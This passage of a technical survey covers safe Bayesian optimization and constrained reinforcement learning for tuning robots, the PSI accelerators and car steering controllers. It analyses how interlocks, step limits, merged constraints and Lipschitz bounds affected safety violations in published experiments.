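Widmer and colleagues began with roughly hand-tuned gains for the quadruped. They treated the gait as a context, as Berkenkamp and colleagues had treated the drone's speed, and tuned first for trotting and then for crawling. They used the deviation of the joint angles from their planned values as a proxy for falling, and the constraint limited that deviation at every moment. The robot fell easily with the starting gains, but after tuning it recovered from pushes and stayed upright with socks on its feet.

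If each gait had 50 trials in each run, the three runs total 300 trials without a violation, so the true violation rate is unlikely to be above about 1%. In simulation, ordinary Bayesian optimization broke the limit in 4.7% of trotting trials and 8% of crawling trials. At those rates, the real robot would have had about 19 violations, so the safe search probably reduced them.

The appendix shows that the safety settings were looser on the real robot than in simulation. The length-scales for the gains were 0.3, compared with 0.05 and 0.1 in simulation. The switching rule also let the real robot move farther from stored states than the simulated one, about one and a half times as far from those with a large safety margin and about three times as far from those with a small one. If the researchers scaled the gains and states the same way in both settings, they were more cautious in simulation,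 where a fall could not damage a robot. This is probably because hundreds of trials were practical in simulation but not on the real robot. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen backup settings can make the global search unsafe or prevent it.

Recent hardware tests are still small. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) introduces a new way to compute the uncertainty and tests it on another Furuta pendulum. After 20 trials from a single safe starting point, the pole swung much less than with the initial controller.

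### When a fall is affordable

Many robots can fall without lasting harm. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) argue for accepting some failures where these are "undesired but not catastrophic". Several of them also worked on GoSafe, so the two approaches don't come from opposing camps.

It is hard to decide what score to record when a robot crashes. Researchers often assign a fixed penalty or, for walking robots, score the distance covered before the fall. A penalty is arbitrary, but the model treats it as a measurement. A penalty that is too harsh lowers the model's predictions for good settings nearby, and one that is too mild lets the search keep returning to settings that make the robot crash.

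Marco and colleagues use two models instead. The first predicts performance and learns only from successful trials. The second predicts a physical quantity that causes the crash, such as motor current. A successful trial provides a measured value of that quantity, while a crash shows only that the value was above some unknown threshold, which the method also estimates. The method then picks the setting with the largest expected improvement multiplied by the probability of not crashing. A setting with an expected improvement of 10 cm in jump height and a 50% risk of crashing scores 5, so the method prefers it to a certain gain of 4 cm, whereas SafeOpt would never try a setting that risky.

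The method was tested on Solo, a light four-legged robot that had to jump as high as possible. If the motors drew too much current, the voltage dropped, the control boards shut everything down and the robot landed badly. Nobody knew the exact limit. With four gains to tune, the robot failed in 10 of 50 trials. The best jump reached 0.784 m, compared with 0.65 m after extensive manual tuning. The paper reports this as a 34% improvement, which is correct if jumps are measured from the robot's resting height of 0.25 m. Measured from the ground, the improvement is 21%.

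The best setting was close to the settings that failed. Its motor currents peaked at a combined 104 amperes, and the method estimated the crash threshold at about 112. An engineer who guessed a cautious limit of 100 amperes would have ruled out this jump.

On a two-dimensional test function with alternating safe and unsafe squares, 79% of the method's trials were safe, compared with about 70% for methods that used penalties. All of SafeOpt's trials were safe, but it never left its first square. This layout is unusually hard for SafeOpt, which may do better on real robots.

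Mechanical precautions can also make falls rarer or less damaging, so that the optimizer needs no safe set. *Online Optimization of Central Pattern Generators for Quadruped Locomotion* (Zhang, Bellegarda and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary Bayesian optimization to tune eight gait parameters on a Go1, the same robot model that Widmer and colleagues used. Each trial took 4.5 seconds, the first two were random, and the whole optimization took less than three minutes. The robot walked on a treadmill, a separate posture controller steadied its body, and the parameters had fixed ranges and changed gradually between trials. In *Scaffolded Learning of In-place Trotting Gait for a Quadruped Robot* (2021), the researchers physically supported the robot and reduced the support as it learned.

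The choice of method depends mainly on how much damage a failure does and how quickly it develops. If someone can simply pick the robot up and continue, tuning with crash constraints will usually find better settings in fewer trials. GoSafeOpt makes sense when a failure means repairs but sensors can detect it early enough for a backup controller to prevent it. It would not have helped Solo, because no backup controller can act once the motors have shut down in mid-jump. When a failure is both damaging and too sudden to interrupt, SafeOpt's restriction to certified settings is a reasonable trade-off, provided that someone can state the safety limit.

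Tests on a sturdy robot can help find that limit. Marco and colleagues suggest storing the electrical current threshold they learned for use in later safety mechanisms on Solo. Ten bad landings on a robot that can withstand them could thus supply the constraint for a later, more cautious search.

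## The proton accelerator and the X-ray laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute

Nobody knew how much current the jumping robot Solo could draw until it had crashed several times. At a large particle accelerator, engineers have usually installed hundreds of detectors before any tuning starts, given each one a limit and connected them to an interlock, which automatically stops the beam when a reading crosses its limit. A tuning algorithm therefore starts with a long list of constraints, and the interlock keeps working whatever the algorithm does.

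Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues tried safe Bayesian optimization under these conditions on two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland (*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, 2022). The tests were demonstrations, although some used the proton accelerator's full production current.

### What stray particles do

The High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) accelerates protons in three stages. A pre-accelerator brings them to 870 keV, a cyclotron called Injector 2 raises their energy to 72 MeV, and a larger ring cyclotron raises it to 590 MeV. (A cyclotron bends particles into a widening spiral and accelerates them on every turn.) The protons then hit targets and produce muons, pions and neutrons for experiments. At a current of 2.2 mA, the beam has a power of 1.3 MW.

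Some protons always stray from the beam, and they damage whatever they hit or make it radioactive. The beam is so powerful that losing even a tiny share of it matters. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) gives the beam's power as 1.42 MW and the efficiency of its extraction from the ring as more than 99.98%. A loss of 0.02% would be about 280 watts. These losses limit how much current HIPA can deliver. If the reading from a single detector exceeds its limit, the interlock stops the beam, and restarting takes time.

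SwissFEL, the X-ray laser, accelerates very short pulses of electrons to 6 GeV and sends them through undulators, long rows of permanent magnets that make the electrons wiggle and emit X-rays. Stray electrons demagnetise the undulators, but this damage builds up over a long time, so a few bad pulses matter much less than they do at HIPA.

### Searching along a line

SafeOpt's list of candidate settings would have 10¹⁶ entries for 16 magnets with only ten values each. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, avoided this by searching one straight line at a time, where a few hundred candidates are enough. But searching along straight lines can miss settings that SafeOpt would reach. If the safe region is U-shaped, for example, a line from one arm to the other passes through unsafe settings.

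The 2022 version adds a limit on step size. One round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm tries settings inside a small ball around the best setting so far, with twice as many trials as there are magnets.
2. It updates its models and picks the setting in the ball with the best predicted performance. The line from the old best setting through this one becomes the search direction.
3. It makes ten trials along that line. Each has to lie within the step limit of the current best setting, which the algorithm updates as results come in.
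4. The next round starts from the best setting on the line.

A round therefore takes 20 trials with five magnets and 42 with 16.

Every trial also has to lie in the safe set. Among the safe settings, the algorithm normally tries the one whose performance could plausibly be best. If a setting outside the safe set looks more promising, the algorithm also considers the safe setting nearest to it, and tries that one instead if the constraints there are more uncertain than the performance of its first choice. Unlike SafeOpt, it expands the safe set only where doing so might improve performance.

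Each constraint compares a detector's signal with its limit:

g = (signal − limit)/limit

A detector with no signal gives −1 and a detector at its limit gives 0. A setting counts as safe if μ + βσ ≤ −τ for every detector, where τ is the safety margin. The margin is needed because the model predicts the average signal, while the interlock reacts to momentary peaks.

### The settings and the operators' ranges

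Kirschner and colleagues used a Matérn 5/2 kernel and set the length-scale to 0.2 of each magnet's permitted range. They restricted each step to 10% of that range and set τ to 0.1, which kept predictions 10% below the limit. They fixed all these values before each run.

The confidence multiplier β was only 1, instead of the usual 2 or 3. At the edge of the safe set, the chance that the true average signal is above the limit then depends on the margin. If the model is right, this chance is 2.3% when σ is 0.1 and 9% when σ is 0.3.

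With these numbers, tuning still starts cautiously. If there is no noise and the worst detector reads half its limit at the starting point (g = −0.5), the safe region extends about 6% of the range in any direction. If that detector reads only a fifth of its limit, the region extends 10%, the same as the step limit.

The paper's plots of step sizes suggest that the step limit applies to straight-line distance. If so, one magnet alone can move by 10% of its range, but 16 magnets moving equally can each move by only 2.5%. The limit is measured from the best setting, so two successive trials on opposite sides of that setting can be 20% apart.

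These percentages depend on the ranges, which the researchers chose with the machine's experts. At HIPA, each magnet could move by 2 amperes either way, a typical range for manual tuning by operators. The experts had to make sure that a change of less than 10% of the range would alter the losses only moderately, without a sudden jump to a critical level. A length-scale of 0.2 then corresponds to 0.8 amperes. If someone doubled the range and left the other settings alone, the model would predict similar beam behavior over 1.6 amperes. The choice of range therefore affects safety, just as β and the margin do.

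### The low-current test

The first experiments used a beam of 100 µA, about a twentieth of the production current. Losses are lower at this current, so the loss signals stay further below their limits. The algorithms tuned five quadrupoles (magnets that focus the beam) in the line between the pre-accelerator and Injector 2 to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals. The researchers started the magnets away from their usual settings to leave room for improvement.

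Any of 224 signals could stop the beam, and each became a separate constraint. Most of the signals came from loss monitors or from current and temperature sensors in the collimators, blocks that trim the edges of the beam. Where a signal had a warning level below its interlock level, the researchers used the warning level as the limit, so the algorithm could exceed it slightly without stopping the beam.

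They compared the safe methods with three that had no model of the constraints. The first, Nelder-Mead, is a simple search method from 1965 that is popular at accelerators. The second, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary algorithm that samples settings around a moving centre. The third was the line search with the constraints removed.

| Method | What happened at 100 µA |
|---|---|
| Nelder-Mead | Exceeded limits at steps 2 to 4, interlock at step 12 |
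| Line search without constraints | Interlock at step 19 |
| CMA-ES | Exceeded a limit at step 12, but finished |
| Three safe line-search variants | Finished without a reported violation |

CMA-ES and all the safe variants reduced the losses to about the same level, and the variant with the step limit did so fastest. CMA-ES has no safety constraints, so the researchers gave it a very small step size (Snuverink, 2022, *Automation of accelerator tuning with safety constraints using Bayesian Optimisation*). This may be why it avoided an interlock.

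The test seems to have included only one run of each method. All three methods without constraints crossed a limit, and none of the three safe variants did. If the constraints made no difference and three of the six runs were going to cross a limit anyway, this exact split would happen by chance one time in 20.

### The missing measurement

The interlock stops the beam before the software records the measurement. The plots of the low-current test therefore show no reading for either interlock, and nobody knows how far the signals exceeded their limits.

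A trial that ends in an interlock is the most informative one about where the danger lies, but it adds nothing to the model. Unless someone intervenes, the model's prediction for that setting stays as favourable as before, and the algorithm could choose the same setting again. The interlock also removes the steepest rises from the log, which makes the machine look safer than it is to an engineer who later uses the log to estimate the length-scale.

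The warning levels also help here, because when a signal is between its warning level and its interlock level, the beam stays on and the model gets a reading above the limit. When an interlock trips, the software could borrow from Marco and colleagues' method for robots that crash and record a value somewhere above the limit.

### The full-current test

The production-current test used about 1,930 µA and all 16 quadrupoles in the same beamline. This time, the researchers did not detune the machine first, because that could have put it in a dangerous state. The starting point was close to the best setting, so there was less to gain.

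This test used an earlier version of the setup, which had no safety margin and merged the 224 signals into a single constraint by taking whichever was closest to its limit. Merging saves a lot of computing because the algorithm needs only one constraint model instead of 224.

CMA-ES caused an interlock, which stopped the beam and ended the run after 50 steps. One of the three safe runs at full current ended the same way after 110 steps, using a variant that moved one magnet at a time. The other two used a variant that first looks for a promising direction and then moves several magnets at once, and both finished without an interlock.

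The paper's abstract describes tuning up to 16 parameters subject to 224 constraints, but neither HIPA test combined the two. The 16-magnet runs had one merged constraint, and the runs with 224 separate constraints tuned only five magnets. The improved setup, with separate constraints and a margin, was used only in the low-current test, so the paper does not show that it would have prevented the interlock at full current.

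### Why the safe variant stopped the beam

Kirschner and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that merging the signals produced a function with sharp bends, which the Gaussian process could not model properly. The other is noise in a detector that was already very close to its limit.

A small calculation shows how merging can go wrong. Suppose that the algorithm raises one magnet's current in steps of 5% of its range, and that two detectors matter:

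| Setting | Detector A | Detector B | Merged constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| +5% | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| +10% | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| +15% (not yet tried) | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Detector B is approaching its limit, but the merged constraint has stayed flat for three trials. With the published kernel, length-scale and β, and no noise, the merged model puts the pessimistic end of its interval for the fourth setting at −0.12 and certifies the setting as safe. A separate model of detector B puts that bound at +0.08 and rules the setting out. Even the 10% margin that the researchers added later would not have kept the merged model from certifying the setting.

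Noise could also have caused the interlock. If a signal averages 2% below its limit and fluctuates with a standard deviation of 5%, about a third of its readings exceed the limit. If it averages 10% below, only 2.3% do. But the fluctuation has to reach the interlock level, and for many signals the constraint was set lower, at the warning level. Noise is therefore a convincing explanation mainly for a detector that had no separate warning level, or one only slightly below the interlock level.

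The low β is a third candidate, though the paper doesn't list it. With β = 1 and no margin, a setting on the edge of the safe set has a 16% chance of exceeding the limit on average, even if the model is correct. Four independent trials at such settings would produce at least one violation about half the time. The role of the length-scale is less certain. The paper recommends smaller length-scales after an interlock and reports that the low-current test used them, which suggests that the earlier setup had longer ones. Elsewhere, though, it describes 0.2 as effective in all the experiments.

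The missing measurement makes it hard to choose between these explanations. According to the caption of the paper's plot, the setup produced wrong confidence intervals, which points to the model rather than to noise alone. The merged constraint seems the most likely main cause, because a model fitted to it has no information about a detector whose reading is rising quickly from a low level. The two successful runs used the same merged constraint, but they are only weak evidence against this explanation because they moved in directions expected to reduce losses, and so probably away from most of the limits. A search that moves one magnet at a time also has to explore directions in which losses rise.

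The remedies are separate constraints, which deal with the sharp bends, and a margin, which allows for noise and partly makes up for a low β. The low-current test introduced both at once, so we can't tell from its clean record which of them mattered.

### How experts checked the safe set

An operator cannot inspect a safe set in 16 dimensions, but can easily read a graph along a single line through that space. During each line search, the software plotted the measurements, and the predictions with their uncertainty, for both the performance and the constraints. It marked the stretches of the line that the model classified as safe in green and the rest in red.

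After the first trial, at the known safe setting, an expert looks at how far the green stretch, the settings the model treats as safe, extends for each magnet and judges whether the machine would tolerate those settings. If not, the researchers shorten the length-scale or narrow the magnet's range. In an artificial example by Kirschner and colleagues, a length-scale of 0.5 puts unsafe settings in the green stretch after one measurement, and the algorithm soon tries one of them.

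The plots are also useful later in a run. A curve that looks much smoother than the measurements, or trials that keep landing near the limit, suggest the model settings are too aggressive. A safe set that hardly grows suggests they are too conservative. If an unexpectedly bad result leaves the model with no machine settings it classifies as safe, the researchers recommend going back to an earlier safe point and restarting with a shorter length-scale.

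This lets experts use knowledge they could never express as an RKHS norm bound, for example that a magnet shouldn't move by half an ampere. But the plots would not have revealed the problem in the two-detector example. An expert would have seen three points in a flat row, well below the limit, with a sensible curve through them. The expert would have needed a separate plot for detector B to notice the danger, and nobody can watch 224 plots at once.

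Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues tried to automate part of this work by learning the length-scales from initial scans of the machine, but their 2019 conference paper, *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL*, reports that they were not yet satisfied with the results. The program that Snuverink presents therefore keeps the operators in charge. They choose the magnets, set individual limits, and can pause the run or return the machine to any earlier step. The program also checks the state of the beam before moving on.

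### Why smaller steps were faster

Limiting the step size saved time at HIPA. Several feedback systems there keep the beam's current and path steady. After every change, the tuning program waits for them to settle before measuring, and they take longer to settle after a large change. Without the limit, the low-current optimization took about 1.5 times as long.

The limit did not worsen the final settings on either machine. Kirschner and colleagues saw no sign that it trapped the search at a mediocre local optimum, although it could in principle. The 224 separate models were a larger burden, adding about 1.5 seconds of computing time to every step. Snuverink gives the total as roughly five seconds per step.

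### SwissFEL

Operators often retune SwissFEL because different experiments need different X-rays. In the 2019 tests, the loss monitors were unavailable for technical reasons, so the safety constraint was a minimum pulse energy. This limit keeps the X-rays strong enough for the people using them but does not protect the machine. It is useful for tuning the laser during an experiment.

The safe version stayed above the minimum and converged faster than the version without the constraint, because the constraint excluded large areas of poor settings. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, it exceeded the pulse energy of the previous expert setting. In another session, the researchers tuned 40 parameters at once and reached good values after about 800 steps.

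By the time of the 2022 paper, 16 loss monitors were working, and the researchers merged them into one constraint. They observed no losses during the run, so the constraint never came into play and the test provides little evidence about safety. It is more informative about the effect of limiting step size. The variants with and without the step limit ended at similar pulse energies, as did CMA-ES, but without the limit the pulse energy often dropped sharply during tuning, which would disturb anyone using the beam.

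The paper gives two different numbers of parameters for this run, with 10 target positions for the electron beam in the text and 24 in the caption of the results plot. The 2019 conference paper lists 24 such targets for the same feedback system, which supports the caption, though the text may describe a different session. The number affects how quickly the search can change direction, because a round takes 30 trials with 10 parameters and 58 with 24.

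### Reinforcement learning on Injector 2

In spring 2025, Haj Tahar and colleagues from PSI and the company Transmutex spent 12 days testing reinforcement learning on Injector 2. A neural network took the beam's timing, losses and current, along with temperatures, as input. It set 14 values: one for each of 12 small correction coils, the current in the main coils, and the voltage of one of the resonators that accelerate the protons. The reward fell when the timing was off, losses rose or the coils were driven too hard, and triggering an interlock added a large penalty.

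This approach to safety differs from SafeOpt's because the learner had no safe set and discovered some of its limits by hitting them. To keep the consequences small, the researchers trained it at only 20 µA, about a hundredth of the usual current, and sent the protons into a beam dump instead of the ring cyclotron. Before training, they also scanned the two most powerful controls by hand to find ranges that left some margin before the interlocks.

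*Development and Experimental Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Methodology* (Haj Tahar, Bocchio and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage software interlock added to act before HIPA's own protection. After a first alarm, the system returned to the last good setting with a small random change. If another alarm followed within 15 seconds, it took control away from the learner until the beam had been stable for at least 40 seconds.

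The researchers trained the network separately for five configurations, which differ in how many turns the protons make before they leave the cyclotron:

| Turns | Active resonators | Time to learn | Interlocks in training | Of these, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | 4.0 hours | 21 | 3 |
| 73 | 3 | 2.3 hours | 12 | 0 |
| 74 | 3 | 5.8 hours | 51 | 3 |
| 89 | 2 | 0.9 hours | 0 | 0 |
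| 60 | 4 | 2.1 hours | 4 | 1 |

That makes 88 interlocks in total for the learner. When operators switched the machine between these configurations by hand, they caused 13 interlocks in four changes and usually needed about ten minutes. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since the learner's count apparently includes software interlock alarms. Still, the operators were faster, and Haj Tahar and colleagues say they did not intend to replace operators for this job.

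The network caused more interlocks at 74 turns than in any other configuration because it started from what it had learned at 73 turns, and the extra turn changed how the beam responded. A narrower range of permitted actions may have helped produce the clean run at 89 turns, as the conference paper suggests.

The trained networks did much better than those still learning. With learning switched off, they ran the machine overnight in three configurations, corrected deliberate disturbances and caused no interlocks. At 74 turns, however, losses rose gradually during the night, and half an hour of retraining the next day brought them down again.

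A network trained at 20 µA also worked at up to 800 µA. The paper reports no interlocks caused by the network in these tests, but some occurred before it could act. The researchers' program moved the controls to random settings to give the network a problem to solve, and at high current some of these settings stopped the beam. The researchers then narrowed the ranges and reduced the largest permitted step.

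### Routine use in 2025 and 2026

The clearest case of everyday use is at the SACLA X-ray laser in Japan. *ML-driven Automated Tuning of SACLA XFEL* (Iwai, 2026) reports that operators got a Bayesian tuning program in 2020 and now use it widely in their daily work. SACLA's wavelengths and beam conditions change every couple of days, so it needs frequent tuning. The program works from lists that give each device a permitted range and a waiting time, and the paper does not describe it as a safe optimizer that learns constraints.

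Preset ranges may be enough on such a machine. In *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics*, Roussel, Edelen and colleagues (2024) judge the methods mature enough for regular operation. They distinguish facilities with high-power beams, where even the beam's thin outer edge can damage equipment, from lower-power facilities that can tolerate an occasional violation.

Other facilities also limit the search directly instead of learning a safe set:

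- At the SuperKEKB collider in Japan, Kato and Mitsuka (2025), in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, tuned three injection settings while the collider was taking data in November and December 2024. The program searched a small region around the current setting, moved the region towards better results and changed the magnets in tiny steps. Injection efficiency rose by up to 32%. This was a field trial.
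- At the TRIUMF laboratory in Canada, Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, let a physics model set the focusing magnets and used Bayesian optimization only to steer the beam. Limits on each device's range and rate of change applied throughout, along with interlocks on beam loss. They report three experiments.
- At Los Alamos in the United States, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, added step limits because ordinary Bayesian optimization can make large and possibly unsafe jumps. Their tests cut losses at the end of the linear accelerator by about 25%.

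Step limits similar to PSI's thus exist elsewhere, but learned constraints seem to have spread less. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any accelerator, including those at PSI, using SafeOpt or a close variant every day. In January 2022, Snuverink called the program ready to use but noted that it still needed an operator. In the 2025 campaign on Injector 2, operators set up each configuration by hand, and Bayesian optimization was only a backup in case reinforcement learning failed.

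Safe reinforcement learning is further from routine use. *First Experimental Demonstration of Machine Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Barchetti and colleagues, 2026) still lists safer transfer between configurations as future work. *Automation of GSI key beam manipulations with AI methods* (Madysa) reports that classical optimizers cut injection losses from 45% to 15% on the real machine at the GSI laboratory in Germany, but that reinforcement learning with constraints has run only in simulation. The *Report on the Advanced Linear Collider Study Group (ALEGRO) Workshop 2026* (2026) describes Bayesian optimization as the mainstream method. It also reports that the Jefferson Laboratory in the United States is developing reinforcement learning with constraints and that other laboratories are trying language-model assistants in the control room. For the whole of HIPA,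 Haj Tahar and colleagues plan to test each part in simulation, then introduce the learner step by step under operator supervision.

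## Steering controllers in a test car and a race car

An interlock can switch off a proton beam almost at once, but a car that has left its path at speed needs time and room to stop. Tuning a car's controller on the track therefore depends more on choosing safe settings before testing them. Researchers in Germany have tuned controllers on a race car and an ordinary estate car, using different assumptions to decide which settings were safe.

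### One adjustable number on a race car

In 2019, Alexander Wischnewski, Johannes Betz and Boris Lohmann of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) used a SafeOpt-type algorithm to find out how hard a driverless race car could corner, brake and accelerate. They kept the car's existing planning and control software and tuned only one factor, which scales the planner's acceleration limits. They wanted the shortest lap time the existing controller could achieve.

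Sideways acceleration in a bend is v²/r, where v is the speed and r the radius, so raising the factor by 10% lets the car corner about 5% faster. As the factor rises, lap times fall until the tyres run out of grip or the controller can no longer hold the planned line. The best setting is therefore very close to dangerous ones. It is hard to calculate in advance because it depends on the tyres, the road, and how the planner and controller work together.

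According to a review by Stenger and colleagues, the Munich researchers reported safety violations caused by wrong model settings. The review lists the study among those that set β to 2 and used a Matérn kernel with short length-scales, fixed in advance. Either these cautious-looking values were still too optimistic, or the researchers chose them after the violations. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) also mentions the violations, but neither paper states how many there were or whether they happened on the track or in simulation. The Munich team described the test on the full-size car as a success, so any violations there were probably minor.

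A Gaussian process with a single length-scale is poorly suited to modelling a car near the limit of its grip. At moderate speeds, a slightly higher factor barely changes how well the car follows its line, but once the tyres begin to slide, the same increase can push the car wide. A length-scale that suits moderate speeds makes the model predict little change even slightly past the point where sliding begins, and the search for shorter lap times leads to those settings. This may be what went wrong in Munich.

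Menn and colleagues cite two 2021 studies in which re-estimating the length-scale as results came in led to violations.

The Munich group moved on to other methods. None of the later titles on TUM's *Alexander Wischnewski* page mentions Bayesian optimization, and two are about tube model predictive control, which plans the car's motion so that it stays within a corridor despite disturbances. *Robust and Data-Driven Control for Autonomous Racing* (Wischnewski, 2023) reports tests of a range of robust and data-driven algorithms on real race cars at several tracks.

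### Safety from a slope and a noise bound

Fiedler and colleagues introduced Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO) in 2024. It judges safety using two numbers that an engineer can at least understand, the steepest possible slope and the largest possible measurement error, instead of the Gaussian process.

Let the safety margin s be the distance between a measured quantity and its limit, so that s must stay at or above 0. (It is the earlier g with the sign reversed.) A trial gives a reading y of the margin at one setting. The engineer supplies the Lipschitz constant L, here the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between settings, and E, the most that a reading can be wrong. A setting at a distance d from the one just tried then counts as safe if

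y − E − L·d ≥ 0

The proof is short:

1. The reading is at most E too high, so the true margin at the tried setting is at least y − E.
2. Moving a distance d reduces the margin by at most L·d. The margin at the new setting is therefore at least y − E − L·d, and the rule accepts the setting only if this is 0 or more.
3. The first setting is safe by assumption, and the algorithm tries only settings that have passed the rule. By induction, every trial in the run is safe.

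If both numbers are right and the starting point is safe, this guarantee rules out any unsafe trial, whereas SafeOpt's theorem allows a failure with probability δ.

Suppose a car may stray at most 2 m from its path and strays 1 m during a lap, so y = 1.0. With E = 0.1, a margin of 0.9 remains. If distances are measured as fractions of each parameter's permitted range, a slope of 4 uses up that margin at a distance of 0.9/4 = 0.225, and a slope of 10 uses it up at 0.9/10 = 0.09.

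| L | Certified distance | Share of the range, one parameter | Share of the search space, three parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.225 | 45% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 18% | 0.3% |

(The shares assume that the tried setting is not close to the edge of the range.)

The original SafeOpt also used L, but applied it to the pessimistic end of the model's interval, while LoSBO applies it to the reading itself. LoSBO uses each reading to certify only the settings near it, which avoids the extrapolation that can make SafeOpt overconfident.

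The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to try next. A poor length-scale or β can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe, so engineers may change both during a run. However, SafeOpt's proof that it will find the best reachable setting no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores some functions badly, though they found none in their experiments. On synthetic functions, LoSBO's final settings achieved on average 91% of the possible improvement over the safety threshold, compared with 82% for SafeOpt with the correct norm bound.

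Menn and colleagues extended the method to several constraints for use on cars and called the result MCLoSBO. Each constraint has its own L and E, and a setting has to satisfy the rule for all of them.

### Where the two numbers come from

Fiedler and colleagues suggest that L could come from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation, and they leave it to practitioners to judge each case. For example, an engineer might know from experience or from a simulator how strongly a car reacts to a change in its steering gains. Established methods for estimating L from measurements don't help here, because the trials that supply the measurements would already have to be safe. Stenger, Menn and colleagues concede that finding an upper bound on L is not trivial.

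Menn and colleagues estimated L for their simulations from a grid of settings combined with expert knowledge. A grid can miss a short stretch where the margin drops steeply. If the margin drops by 0.5 over 0.02 of the range and the grid points are 0.1 apart, the slope estimated from the grid is 5, while the true slope is 25. Engineers have to use expert knowledge to account for such stretches, for example by knowing where a controller is likely to start oscillating.

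The assumption is easier to meet if the margin varies continuously, because L then only has to hold for settings that are still safe. How violently the car behaves beyond the limit doesn't matter, since the margin first has to fall to zero, which takes a distance of at least s/L.

LoSBO might therefore have prevented the race car's violations, but only if someone had known how steeply the margin falls as the tyres lose grip. A test driver could discuss that slope more easily than an RKHS norm, but it may not be any easier to estimate accurately.

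E is usually easier to judge, because sensors have specifications and engineers can repeat measurements. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that users may want to set E to twice the largest real error. Otherwise, a setting at the edge of the safe set, with a true margin just above 0, can produce a reading below 0, which looks like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. In the example with L = 4, doubling E to 0.2 avoids such false alarms and shortens the certified distance only slightly, from 0.225 to 0.2.

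### The Opel on the test track

Researchers from RWTH Aachen University and the car-parts maker ZF ran MCLoSBO on an Opel Astra Sports Tourer. They submitted the work to a 2024 conference, and the paper appeared in January 2025. Tuning a controller by hand takes time and expertise, and engineers have to repeat it for cars with different drive trains, wheels and dampers, which respond differently to the same controller.

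The car drove itself around a closed course with two straights and two bends, reaching about 55 km/h on the straights. A separate controller with fixed settings managed its speed. The optimizer tuned up to three parameters of the steering controller, and each lap was one trial. The score combined the average errors in position and direction with the largest distance from the path.

The first constraint kept the car within 2 m of its path. The second limited its yaw rate, the speed at which it turns about its vertical axis, to 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second. At 55 km/h, this limit corresponds to a sideways acceleration of about 3 m/s², or 0.3 g. To test it, the software introduced a false 1 m path error on the longest straight, roughly as if a gust had pushed the car sideways, and recorded the peak yaw rate as the controller corrected the error.

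The researchers needed the yaw limit because some settings followed the bends closely but made the car swing from side to side on the straight. A limit on path error alone would have allowed these settings, just as it allowed the time constants that crashed Berkenkamp and colleagues' drone. The car's researchers, however, used both limits from the start.

Stopping after every lap would have been impractical, so the optimizer chose the next settings while the car was still driving with the current ones. It temporarily used the model's prediction for the unfinished lap in place of a measured result. Only completed laps counted towards the safe set.

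| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters tuned | 1 | 3 |
| Laps | 15 | 13 |
| L for the path limit | 4 | 10 |
| L for the yaw limit | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Improvement over that run's start | 70% | about 28% |
| Violations | None | None |

The first run started from a deliberately conservative setting, which accounts for some of its large gain. It explored nearly the whole safe set and found its best setting close to the edge of that set. For the second run, the researchers started from a reasonable safe setting found in the first and let all three parameters vary. The two percentages therefore have different baselines, and multiplying them would give the total gain only if the second run had started from the first run's best setting.

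L for the path limit rose to 10 because it now had to cover changes in all three parameters at once. If the margin's slope along each parameter were at most 4, its slope in the steepest combined direction could reach 4√3, or about 6.9, so 10 leaves some room. L for the yaw limit stayed at 1.5, half the value of 3 used in the simulations, although that margin can also change faster when the parameters move together. Menn and colleagues attribute the car's values to expert knowledge and insights from simulation, but don't say why the real car should respond half as steeply.

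The yaw limit probably determined how fast the search could proceed. Even with no yaw at all, the margin on this constraint could not exceed 0.2. If the car used the same E = 0.1 as the simulations, a lap with no yaw would certify settings at most 0.1/1.5, or 0.067 of the range, away, and a lap with a peak yaw rate above 0.1 would certify nothing new. An L of 3 instead of 1.5 would have halved the maximum distance. Choosing 1.5 therefore made the 28 laps more productive but left less room for error.

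A copilot could follow the model and the readings on plots that the software updated during the test. With one parameter, such a plot shows the entire range, so a person can see a curve approaching its limit. Menn and colleagues conclude that the method worked without strong reliance on expert knowledge, but that is true only of the lap-by-lap choice of settings. Experts set the range of each parameter, and people also supplied the starting point and both slopes.

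The trial was a demonstration, and its 28 laps without a violation are too few to rule out a considerable risk. If each lap had a 10% chance of a violation, all 28 would still be clean about one time in twenty. Stenger and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that Bayesian optimization can save time and expertise when engineers adapt a controller to a new vehicle, but they leave it out of their table of five car studies, which does include the race car.

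### SafeOpt in the same simulator

Before the drives, Menn and colleagues compared MCLoSBO in a simulation of the car with SafeOpt-MC, the algorithm Berkenkamp and colleagues used on their drone. Menn's group tuned one, two and three parameters and ran each experiment 100 times. Neither algorithm violated a constraint.

The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the Lipschitz rule is safer for this car. Both methods may have been safe because the margins changed gently and the SafeOpt-MC settings suited those margins. Fiedler and colleagues found violations in numerical tests with SafeOpt's usual β, but they used randomly generated functions rather than a model of a car.

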